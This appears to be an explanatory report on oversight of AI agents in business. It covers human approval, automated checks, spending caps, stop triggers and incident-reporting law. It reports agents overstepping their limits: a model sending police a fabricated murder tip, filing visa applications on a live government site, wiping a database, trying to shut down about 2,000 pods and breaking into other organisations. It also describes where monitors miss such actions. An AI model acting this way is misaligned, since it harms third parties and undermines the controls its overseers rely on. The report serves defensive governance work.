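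Yan's results give no sign that cutting prompts from 18 to about 11 makes people more careful. Another group of participants wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 in the group that reviewed everything. When a prompt concerned an action beyond the user's request, the rule-writing group approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the other group. The two groups didn't see the same mix of prompts, and Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, so the gap may have other causes. Fatigue may matter only at volumes much higher than 18 prompts.

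#### Approving rules instead of transactions

The stage at which a person reviews an agent's work may matter more than the number of reviews. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a case study from the FSB's June draft in which a large bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud, too many for people to approve each decision. An agent proposes new detection rules, and the bank's analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. The bank's fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year, though the agent was only one contributor.

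The invoice firm could likewise have a person approve every new supplier, change of bank details and change to the rules for matching invoices with orders. One careful check of a bank account protects every later payment to it. These approvals are also more like reviewing a plan than a single command, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often.

#### Checking the reviewers

The override rates and response times that IMDA suggests tracking can also help a firm check the agent and the formula. JPMorganChase notes that repeated overrides can reveal a problem with the agent as well as with the reviewer. If clerks keep correcting the same supplier's invoices, the firm should fix the agent or stop giving it those invoices. Response times can test the catch rate assumed in the formula. If the median review takes 20 seconds instead of four minutes, the firm has no basis for expecting a catch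 rate of 80%.

A history of approvals is weak evidence that an agent should have more freedom. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Software that learned from their choices could wrongly treat this habit as a preference and stop asking for approval.

The firm can measure its reviewers' catch rate by copying Anthropic's method. It could mix 20 false invoices into a month's reviews and have software block payment on any that a reviewer approves. Reviewers with an 80% catch rate would stop about 16, and those with a 20% rate would stop about four, a difference too large to be due to chance. The false invoices should include realistic hidden errors, because a test with only obvious errors would overstate every reviewer's catch rate.

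*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI, so that they keep the skill to judge the AI's output. It also advises against letting people approve output they benefit from. By that standard, a manager whose bonus depends on paying suppliers quickly should not review payments.

### Automated checks before or instead of a person

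Unlike a person, an automated check doesn't become less attentive after 50 approval prompts. Anthropic's check allows routine actions and uses a language model to judge the rest. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade the model to approve an action. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking a person.

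The check's performance varied between tests. It caught 89% of the planted commands in the study with testers. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

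In the tester study, adding a person to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, or 5%. They caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, which suggests that the testers and the check tended to miss the same ones. A firm that multiplied the two miss rates as if they were independent would therefore overestimate its protection.

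An invoice firm can often use simpler checks, such as comparing the bank account with the last one used or searching for duplicates. If such a check costs 5 cents and catches half of the agent's errors, it pays for itself on any invoice above €40. With half the errors already gone, the break-even amount for a human reviewer doubles to €4,000. The reviewer would also see a wrong payment only once in 400 invoices, which makes it even harder to stay alert.

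### Officials who doubt the human in the loop

Some regulators have begun to question how much firms should rely on individual approvals. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that Bank of England and FSB executives considered it more important to retain overall accountability. According to The Asian Banker, the FSB's June draft favours "human-in-command" oversight for agents, in which people set the limits of an agent's autonomy instead of approving each decision, because case-by-case review doesn't scale. The draft still keeps approval for large transactions.

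Industry members of a consortium that the Bank of England runs with the Financial Conduct Authority have raised similar doubts. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record their concern that keeping a human in the loop may become harder as firms move agents from the back office to market-facing work. One member said errors might become hard to detect. In the June minutes, members proposed more testing as an alternative, including war games that explore how a system responds to unexpected inputs. These are the members' views and don't indicate future policy.

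A manager who must answer for every wrong payment has a reason to fund good tests and to notice when reviewers approve payments without checking them. But accountability alone can't stop a wrong payment before it goes out, as an approval step can. An agent that pays an invoice every 29 seconds will make many payments before the manager sees the monthly report. If the invoice firm relies less on approvals, it needs limits that apply automatically.

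## Caps on total exposure and automatic stops

The €2,000 approval trigger does not stop any of the invoice agent's 700 smaller payments a day, even if a fault has made all of them wrong. To limit the total damage, the firm needs an aggregate cap, a hard limit on how much an agent may do in a given period.

Most authorisation software can't enforce a cap on total exposure by itself. Tallam (2026) explains in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that this software decides each request independently and keeps no record of earlier ones, so it can't recognise a harmful sequence of actions that are each permitted. Enforcing a cap requires a running total that the software checks before every payment.

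### What to cap and where

A cap on money alone misses some faults that other caps would catch. The table shows a possible set of caps for the invoice agent, with invented figures.

| Quantity | Normal level per hour | Cap per hour | Fault the cap catches | Fault the cap misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved payments | €52,500 | €80,000 | The agent pays every invoice twice | The agent pays the wrong accounts at its usual pace |
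| Number of payments | 88 | 130 | The agent splits invoices into hundreds of small payments | A few payments for ten times the right amount |
| Ledger entries changed | 125 | 190 | The agent overwrites last year's entries | One wrong entry |
| Computing and software fees | €10 | €30 | The agent retries a failed step in a loop | A mistake that costs nothing to make |

The ledger agent that ran up a $50,000 bill incurred fees of a little over $3 per request. A cap of $500 an hour would have stopped it after about 150 requests, probably within its first minute.

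Like any hard limit, the cap must be enforced outside the model, because the model might add up its payments wrongly or accept a forged invoice that lists a higher limit. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) argues that developers should design every safeguard as if an attacker already had full control of the agent. It recommends rate limits, budget caps and circuit breakers (switches that cut off an agent automatically), but reports no measurements of how well they work.

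The firm also has to keep one total for all its agents. If three copies of the invoice agent each had their own cap of €80,000 an hour, together they could pay out €240,000 an hour. The software should add a payment to the total when the agent submits it, because by the time the bank confirms one payment, the agent may have submitted many more.

### How long a fault can run

The €80,000 cap is about 50% above the normal hourly total, so a busy morning won't set it off. Once the agent reaches the cap, the software refuses further unapproved payments until the hourly total falls. Suppose a fault makes every payment wrong and pushes the total up to the cap. The firm's loss is then:

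loss = cap per hour × hours until the agent stops × share not recovered

If the firm takes two hours to notice the fault and stop the agent, the agent pays out €160,000. The firm recovers half and loses €80,000, which is within the board's limit of €100,000. If it takes four hours, the firm loses €160,000.

Whether the cap is safe therefore depends on how fast the firm reacts. To stay within €100,000, the firm has to stop the agent within two and a half hours. If it moved the work to a 14-hour night shift with nobody on duty, it would have to lower the cap to about €14,000 an hour. A complete rule includes both the cap and the response time: "No more than €80,000 an hour in unapproved payments, and someone who can stop the agent within two hours."

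A cap low enough to keep the loss within the board's limit by itself would also block ordinary work. The limit corresponds to €200,000 paid in error, and the agent's normal payments reach that total in less than four hours, so a daily cap at that amount would stop the agent around lunchtime every day. If the agent sends payments to the wrong accounts at its usual pace, it never reaches the hourly cap, and the firm loses €26,250 an hour, passing €100,000 after about 3.8 hours.

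The definition of an hour also matters. If the total resets on the hour, the agent can pay out €80,000 at 10:59 and another €80,000 at 11:00. A two-hour fault that spans three clock hours could cost €120,000. The firm can prevent this by counting the payments made in the previous 60 minutes.

### Choosing a stop trigger

Since some faults never reach a cap, the firm also needs a stop trigger based on errors. At an error rate of 0.5%, the agent's 700 unapproved payments contain 3.5 errors a day on average. Some days will have none and others six or seven, although nothing about the agent has changed. If the errors are independent, the chance of exactly *k* errors on a day that averages λ is roughly:

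P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

This is the Poisson distribution. For each possible trigger, adding up the chances gives the probability of a false alarm on a normal day and the probability that the trigger would fire if the error rate tripled to 1.5%, or 10.5 errors a day.

| Errors in a day that stop the agent | Chance on a normal day | False alarms in 250 working days | Chance on a day when the rate has tripled |
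|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14% | 36 | 95% |
| 7 | 6.5% | 16 | 90% |
| 9 | 1% | 2 or 3 | 72% |
| 12 | 0.03% | One in about 14 years | 36% |

A trigger of nine misses a tripled error rate on 28% of days, but would miss it two days in a row only about 8% of the time. Each missed day costs the firm about €2,100, because the agent makes seven extra wrong payments of €600 each and the firm recovers half the money.

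False alarms also cost money, because clerks have to process the agent's 700 payments themselves while it is off. At four minutes each, that takes 47 hours and costs €2,800. On these figures, a trigger of nine is better than seven, because lowering it to seven would add about €39,000 a year in false-alarm costs and save less than €600 each time the error rate tripled.

The calculation depends on the measured error rate of 0.5%. If the true rate was 1.5% all along, which the test couldn't rule out, a trigger of nine would stop the agent on 72% of days. The firm should recalculate the trigger after the agent's first few weeks of live work.

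Errors may also arrive in clusters. If one supplier changes its invoice layout, the agent might misread ten invoices in a morning and set off the trigger, even though the rest of its work is fine. The firm could then suspend payments to that supplier only. Tallam proposes several responses short of stopping the agent completely, including pausing it, escalating to a person and narrowing what it may do.

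#### Errors that come to light late

The figures above assume the firm learns of every error on the day it happens. If every payment suddenly went wrong, nine errors would accumulate in about six minutes and cost €2,700. In practice, firms find some errors weeks later and never find others.

If the firm finds only half the errors on the day they occur, it would see an average of 1.75 on a normal day and 5.25 on a day when the error rate triples. The chance that a trigger of nine errors detects the tripled rate would fall from 72% to about 9%. Lowering the trigger to six would bring the false alarm rate back to about 1%, but it would detect the tripled rate on only 43% of the days it occurs.

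Checking a sample is a better way to detect a large fault quickly. If a clerk checks 30 of the 700 payments each day, the sample will contain 0.15 errors on average, and two or more will occur by chance on only about 1% of days, so the firm can stop the agent at the second error. If every payment is wrong and the clerk spreads the checks over the day, one every 16 minutes, the second error will appear within about half an hour. If the clerk does all 30 checks at five o'clock, the fault can continue all day. The sample is worse at detecting smaller changes, and would catch a tripled error rate on only about 8% of days.

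The firm can also use signals available immediately, such as payments the bank rejects, several suppliers' money going to one account, or repeated attempts at the same step. JPMorganChase recommends assessing whether an agent can detect when a system it depends on is failing, avoid "repeated or compounding retries" and hand its work to a person. It also suggests defining thresholds for pausing agents that support critical services, but doesn't propose values.

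### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges. The software wasn't an AI agent, but it acted without a person approving each step. Knight had several limits that should have contained the damage. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found when it investigated.

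Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the market. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped the old function once a customer's order was filled, without retesting the function. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled.

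In 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and $3.15 billion of short positions.

| Limit or warning | Why it didn't stop the losses |
|---|---|
| A $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades | Knight hadn't connected it to any software that could block orders |
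| A cap that kept an order's price within 9.5% of the market price | It didn't apply to orders received before the market opened, such as these 212, and it limited price rather than quantity |
| A screen that showed the firm's positions | It sent no alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
| 97 automatic e-mails about the old function, sent before the market opened | Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |
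| An automatic shutdown when losses exceeded a limit | It covered only certain strategies of one trading group |

Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because the account held trades from several sources. If Knight's positions grew evenly, they passed the $2 million limit in less than a second. Blocking further orders at that limit would probably have kept the loss to a tiny fraction of what it was, even allowing for orders already on their way to the market.

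Knight had no procedure for shutting the router down. Its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too. The SEC concluded that Knight's engineers had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. At the invoice firm, the person on duty should likewise be able to cut off the agent's access to payments before anyone knows what is wrong.

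Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent such losses. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. As set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), it requires a broker with direct access to a stock market to have controls that:

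- reject any order that would take a customer or the broker itself over a total credit or capital threshold set in advance;
- reject orders whose price or size is out of bounds, judged one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates;
- stay under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with narrow exceptions.

The broker must also describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

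The rule contains no dollar amounts, since a suitable figure depends on the broker's business. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says that choosing the amount takes "reasonable business judgment". The broker should be prepared to show why it chose the amount, how the amount meaningfully limits exposure and how it checks that the amount remains appropriate. The controls must be automatic if any electronic system is involved in executing the trade, but they may be manual for an order handled entirely by hand.

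Knight broke the rule partly because its staff, when reviewing the controls, didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. They only listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, without certifying that its controls did comply. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

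Brokers still make similar mistakes. *Market Access Rule*, from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, lists firms that set unreasonable thresholds, couldn't document their reasons for them, or relied on separate controls without considering the total. Some also lacked procedures for temporary changes, including a way to make sure a raised threshold was lowered again.

No such rule covers the invoice firm, but most of the same requirements would suit a payment agent. The firm would check the total before each payment goes out and record why it set the cap at €80,000. If it raised the cap to €120,000 for the busy last day of the month, the software would reset it to €80,000 the next morning.

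### Limits on agents that spend money

Some payment systems already set exact limits for agents. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs UPI, the country's instant-payment system, which has a service called UPI Circle that lets account holders authorize someone else to pay from their account. According to NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024), a person with full delegation can spend up to ₹5,000 (about $53) per transaction and ₹15,000 (about $158) a month.

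In October 2025, NPCI extended the service to devices and software, including AI agents. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the same two limits and adds a total cap of ₹5,000 for the first 24 hours. An agent may pay only merchants in India.

The monthly limit caps the damage from repeated errors. An agent that made the largest permitted payment each time would reach the limit after three payments, however fast it worked. The first-day limit caps the user's loss from a badly configured agent at ₹5,000 that day, which gives the user time to notice the problem. But the monthly limit applies to each device, and a user can link five, so five faulty agents could spend ₹75,000 a month.

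Another Indian service, Reserve Pay, lets customers set money aside for several later payments, and banks cap the amount at ₹10,000 for up to 90 days, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Allow AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments*. If an agent can draw only on that money, the user can't lose more than ₹10,000, even if nobody notices a fault for a month. The invoice firm could do the same by paying small invoices from a separate account. If a person checked a sample of payments every two hours before topping the account up to €160,000, a fault between checks could cost at most €80,000 after recoveries.

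These Indian limits may change. NPCI had planned to launch a payment protocol for agents in September 2026, and Deccan Chronicle's sources said NPCI might revisit the Reserve Pay limits for agents. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) then reported that NPCI had postponed the launch while it awaited the central bank's clearance. Unresolved concerns included how to protect users and who is liable when an agent goes wrong.

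Developers of payment standards are building ways to express spending limits, but they let users choose the amounts. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced, a user gives the agent a digital mandate. The *Payment Mandate* specification lets the mandate include a range for each payment, a total budget for repeated payments and a list of permitted merchants. For example, a user could let an agent spend €20 to €60 at a time at two named shops, up to €200 in total.

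The total budget is harder to enforce than the range, because someone has to track spending across merchants. If two shops each checked a €200 budget without knowing about the other purchase, the agent could spend €400. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a proposal from EMVCo, a standards body for card payments. A shared service would track each mandate, including any cumulative spending limit, so that every company involved in a payment could consult the same record.

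Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* announces a system that gives shops and banks cryptographic proof of what the user authorised. The proof could help settle a dispute after an agent overspends, but it prevents overspending only if someone checks the payment against it before the money moves.

### Limits on agents that change or delete data

Claude Code returns to human approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's documentation, lists these limits and says users can't change them. It also says that when the agent runs unattended and has no way to ask anyone, the software still refuses the blocked actions but doesn't stop the run, so the agent can keep trying other approaches. A firm that runs the agent this way needs its own program to end the session after a set number of refusals.

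A trigger that counts refusals also can't help when the check wrongly allows an action, and one permitted command can destroy a database. A spending cap would not have stopped Cursor from wiping a company's database in nine seconds, because deleting data costs almost nothing. A cap on the number of commands would have helped only if the deletion took many of them.

A cap on records might have worked if software outside the agent had estimated how many records each command would delete and refused anything above, say, 100. The surest protection would have been to deny the agent permission to delete the database. The company could have restored most of its data from a backup that the agent couldn't reach, though this would not have prevented the deletion.

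Ordinary permissions are often too coarse to set these limits because they allow or forbid a whole type of action. Podala Narasimha gives an example from Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers. An agent may need permission to change how many copies of a program are running, but that also lets it set the number to zero. The paper includes a rule that rejects zero and blocks deletions. Kubernetes itself enforces the rule, so the rule holds even if the agent uses a stolen password to get around its usual controls.

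A cap on the number of systems affected is more useful when an agent must be allowed to delete some things but not thousands. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. The automated check caught the commands before they ran. If it had missed them, a cap of 20 pods an hour would have limited the shutdown to about 1% of the pods in the first hour, as long as the software counted pods rather than commands.

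## Escalating an incident inside the firm and to the authorities

Suppose the ninth error of the day stops the invoice agent at four o'clock on a Friday. Someone has to decide whether to ask the bank to recall the payments, whether the agent may run again on Monday and whether an authority needs to know. Knight Capital's engineers had no guidance on questions like these.

A firm can settle these questions in advance by defining severity levels. Each level needs a trigger, a person who decides, a time limit and a person who may restart the agent. The table shows an example for the invoice agent, with invented figures.

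| Level | Trigger | Who decides, and how soon | Who may restart the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One wrong payment, or a blocked attempt at a forbidden action | Accounts-payable manager, the same day | The agent keeps running |
| 2 | The stop trigger fires, or the expected loss exceeds €5,000 | Accounts-payable manager, within 30 minutes | Accounts-payable manager, once someone has found the cause |
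| 3 | The expected loss exceeds €50,000, or the agent sends anything to an outsider without authority | Finance director and a lawyer, within two hours | Finance director and risk officer together, after a new test |
| 4 | The expected loss exceeds €100,000, or a person is in danger | Chief executive, at once | Chief executive, after telling the board |

The triggers use the expected loss because the firm may not know the confirmed loss for weeks. The time limits depend on how fast losses grow. If the agent sent every unapproved payment to the wrong account, the firm would lose €26,250 an hour, and losses would pass €5,000 in about 11 minutes and €50,000 in just under two hours. A level 2 incident could therefore reach level 3 before a manager with two hours to respond has acted.

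A restart needs a stated condition as well as a named person to approve it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, includes verifying and strengthening an agent's containment before it resumes work. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to deployers. For the invoice agent, the condition might be that someone has found the cause of the incident and the repaired agent has passed a test on new invoices. If nobody can find the cause, the firm could restart the agent on 100 invoices a day and have a clerk approve every payment, which would take the clerk just under seven hours a day.

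### Reporting thresholds with figures in them

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Its reporting thresholds are in Delegated Regulation 2024/1772. A firm must report an incident that affects a critical service and meets at least two of these criteria:

- **Clients and transactions:** it affects more than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, more than 30% of the financial counterparties involved, or more than 10% of the average daily number or value of transactions. Any effect on a client the firm has identified as especially important also counts.
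- **Cost:** it costs the firm more than €100,000.
- **Time:** it lasts longer than 24 hours, or causes more than two hours' downtime in a system that supports a critical function.
- **Geography:** it affects at least two EU countries.
- **Reputation:** it attracts media coverage or repeated complaints, for example.
- **Data:** it damages or exposes data in a way that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to comply with regulation.

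A malicious break-in that affects a critical service and could lead to data loss is reportable even if it meets no other criterion. The firm must send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send a fuller report within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the fuller one.

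Under DORA, a firm counts costs toward the €100,000 threshold without subtracting any money it recovers. The invoice firm's board also has a €100,000 limit, but it counts losses after recoveries. If the firm were a bank that recovered half of every wrong payment, an incident would meet DORA's cost criterion when the board counted only €50,000 in losses. A bank should therefore record the amounts both before and after recoveries. Otherwise, staff may wait until losses reach the board's limit and miss the legal deadline.

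California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

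- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and this leads to death or injury.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage in one event.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
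- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, covers much the same incidents but sets a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A firm that uses such a system must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. These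 duties have practical effect only once the high-risk rules apply.

The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". That duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

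| Rule | Does it reach a deploying firm? | Does it reach a model developer? |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Yes, if it is a financial firm | No, unless it is itself a financial firm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, it must inform the provider and authorities | Only if it also provides the high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No | Yes, for the most capable models |
| SB 53 | No | Yes, for frontier models |
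| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Yes, for frontier models |

None of the five rules applies to the hypothetical invoice firm, because it is not a financial firm, trains no models and doesn't use its agent for a high-risk purpose.

### A €90,000 payment error at a bank

Suppose an agent that handles transfers at an EU bank sends €90,000 of an ordinary customer's money to the wrong account in the same country. The bank must refund the customer. If staff correct the error that afternoon, the cost stays below €100,000 and the incident is over within 24 hours, so the bank probably doesn't have to report it under DORA.

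If the agent made the same mistake on a Friday evening and nobody corrected it until Monday, the incident would last more than 24 hours. DORA also counts staff time, advice and compensation as costs. If these added €12,000, the total would be €102,000, and the bank would have to report the incident even if it later recovered the €90,000.

Whether an incident meets the transaction criterion also depends on the size of the business. Suppose the agent instead made 150 wrong payments of €600, also worth €90,000 in total. At a small payments company that handles 1,000 transfers a day, these would be 15% of daily transfers, enough to meet the criterion. At a bank that handles a million a day, they would be 0.015%.

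It is less clear whether DORA would cover a wrong payment to one of the bank's own suppliers. The Act defines an ICT-related incident as one that compromises the security of the firm's systems, and an agent that misreads an invoice may not have done that. A broader definition covers faults in the payment services a bank provides, but paying its own bills isn't one of those services. The bank's lawyers should decide how to treat such errors before one happens, because four hours leaves little time to settle the question.

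None of the AI laws would require anyone to report the €90,000 error. Transferring money isn't one of the AI Act's high-risk uses, and California's threshold for property damage is roughly 10,000 times larger.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described this and other cases in which Claude had submitted forms, run commands or reached restricted data when it should not have. No outsider had attacked or tricked the model.

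According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms.

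The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police department did not know about it until Anthropic got in touch. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine or ten days later, on 7 October according to press reports or 8 October according to Anthropic. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

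Anthropic judged that the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact". In the Philadelphia case, this was because the police website's spam filter caught the tip, and a more convincing one might have reached a detective.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". It set no figure for restoring access, such as the share of planted violations that the monitoring must catch. The company has also built software that blocked every case in the report when tested. The result is encouraging, but the developers already knew those cases, so it doesn't establish how well the software would catch new ones.

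#### Whether any rule required a report

California's definition would not have covered the tip, even if Haiku 4.5 counts as a frontier model. Nobody died or was physically injured, there was no catastrophic risk, and the model misled the police rather than its developer. The RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, probably wouldn't cover the tip either. The tip also caused none of the harms in the EU AI Act's definition, and DORA doesn't apply to Anthropic's tests.

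NIST, NSA and CISA use a broader term, "control incident", for significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the operator's policies or controls, including implicit ones. A company could argue either way about whether the test agent's false tip to the police counts. Anyone would assume that a test agent shouldn't send one, but the instructions didn't rule it out, and Anthropic had told the model to make up tasks and perform them. The definition excludes actions directed by an attacker, so it doesn't cover an invoice agent that pays a forged bill.

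On the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's Super Intelligence Force made a much broader demand that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", in a statement quoted in Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force was also responding to 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model had filed on a live State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. It said notification was "not optional", but didn't define an incident, set a deadline in hours or specify a penalty. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for AI labs to report incidents to the government.

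The demand is addressed to AI companies, so it probably doesn't apply to a wholesaler that uses an AI agent to handle invoices. If that agent e-mailed the tax authority and falsely accused a supplier of fraud, no AI incident rule would require the wholesaler to report it. But an EU firm might have to report it under data-protection law. If the e-mail exposed a sole trader's bank details, for example, the firm would have 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

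### What the reporting rules miss

#### Harm that costs the firm nothing

A false accusation can badly hurt a supplier without immediately costing the firm money. DORA's reputation criterion would capture media coverage of the accusation, but not the harm to the supplier if the media didn't report it. Level 3 in the invoice firm's table therefore includes any unauthorised message to an outsider, regardless of financial loss. The firm should also contact the recipient promptly, because a tax inspector who knows that an agent wrote the e-mail by mistake can disregard it.

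#### Near misses

Under DORA, two or more incidents within six months count as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. Two €90,000 errors with the same cause would therefore exceed the €100,000 cost threshold. But near misses that cost nothing don't add to the total, so even a hundred blocked attempts to pay a fraudster would not reach the threshold.

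The invoice firm could count near misses separately and, for example, raise an incident from level 1 to level 2 after three blocked attempts at the same forbidden action in a month. Sharing near misses outside the firm is harder, because an admission could invite a lawsuit or an investigation. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the Super Intelligence Force has urged US agencies to limit liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. Such limits wouldn't help with events too small to count as critical.

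#### Incidents that nobody has found

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't make firms discover incidents sooner. If the Philadelphia tip had been reportable in California, Anthropic would have met the 15-day deadline, even though the police heard about the tip more than 80 days after the model sent it. New York's 72-hour deadline would have brought the report forward by about a week at most.

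Even a company looking for such events can have difficulty finding them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three break-ins at other organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, in a set of records the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe. It discovered the Philadelphia tip 19 days after publishing that result.

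The invoice agent is much easier to monitor because it rarely needs to contact anyone. Software could check every outgoing message against a list of permitted recipients, block messages to anyone else and alert the manager within minutes. An agent that browses the open web has no such list, so the firm needs to search the agent's records on a fixed schedule and set a maximum time between an action and its review.

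#### Developer or deploying firm

A bank may use an agent that a software supplier built on another company's model. The bank knows that a payment went wrong, the supplier knows how it configured the agent, and the model's developer may know that the same fault has affected other customers. Under DORA, the bank remains responsible for reporting the incident even if it outsources the reporting. SB 53 requires the developer to report an incident only after discovering it, and does not require the developer's customers to tell it about one.

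NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. Until that is done, firms have to assign these responsibilities in their contracts. For example, a bank with 24 hours to notify its supervisor could require its supplier to report faults within four hours and to preserve the agent's logs.

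A contract can't help a firm that runs a freely downloadable model with no supplier. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that open models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting. They point out that people had already downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, many of them for finance and business operations.

However, uncertainty over who should report can't explain the delay in Philadelphia. Anthropic had both developed and deployed the model, so it had no one else to wait for.

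## Thresholds set by the companies that build the models

The invoice firm knows what tasks its agent will do, so it can test the agent on 600 of its own invoices. The company that trained the underlying model has to choose safeguards before it knows who its customers are or how they will use the model. One customer may use it to pay invoices, another to write software and another to plan a break-in. The developer therefore usually starts from what the model is able to do, rather than from a tolerable loss per event as the invoice firm did.

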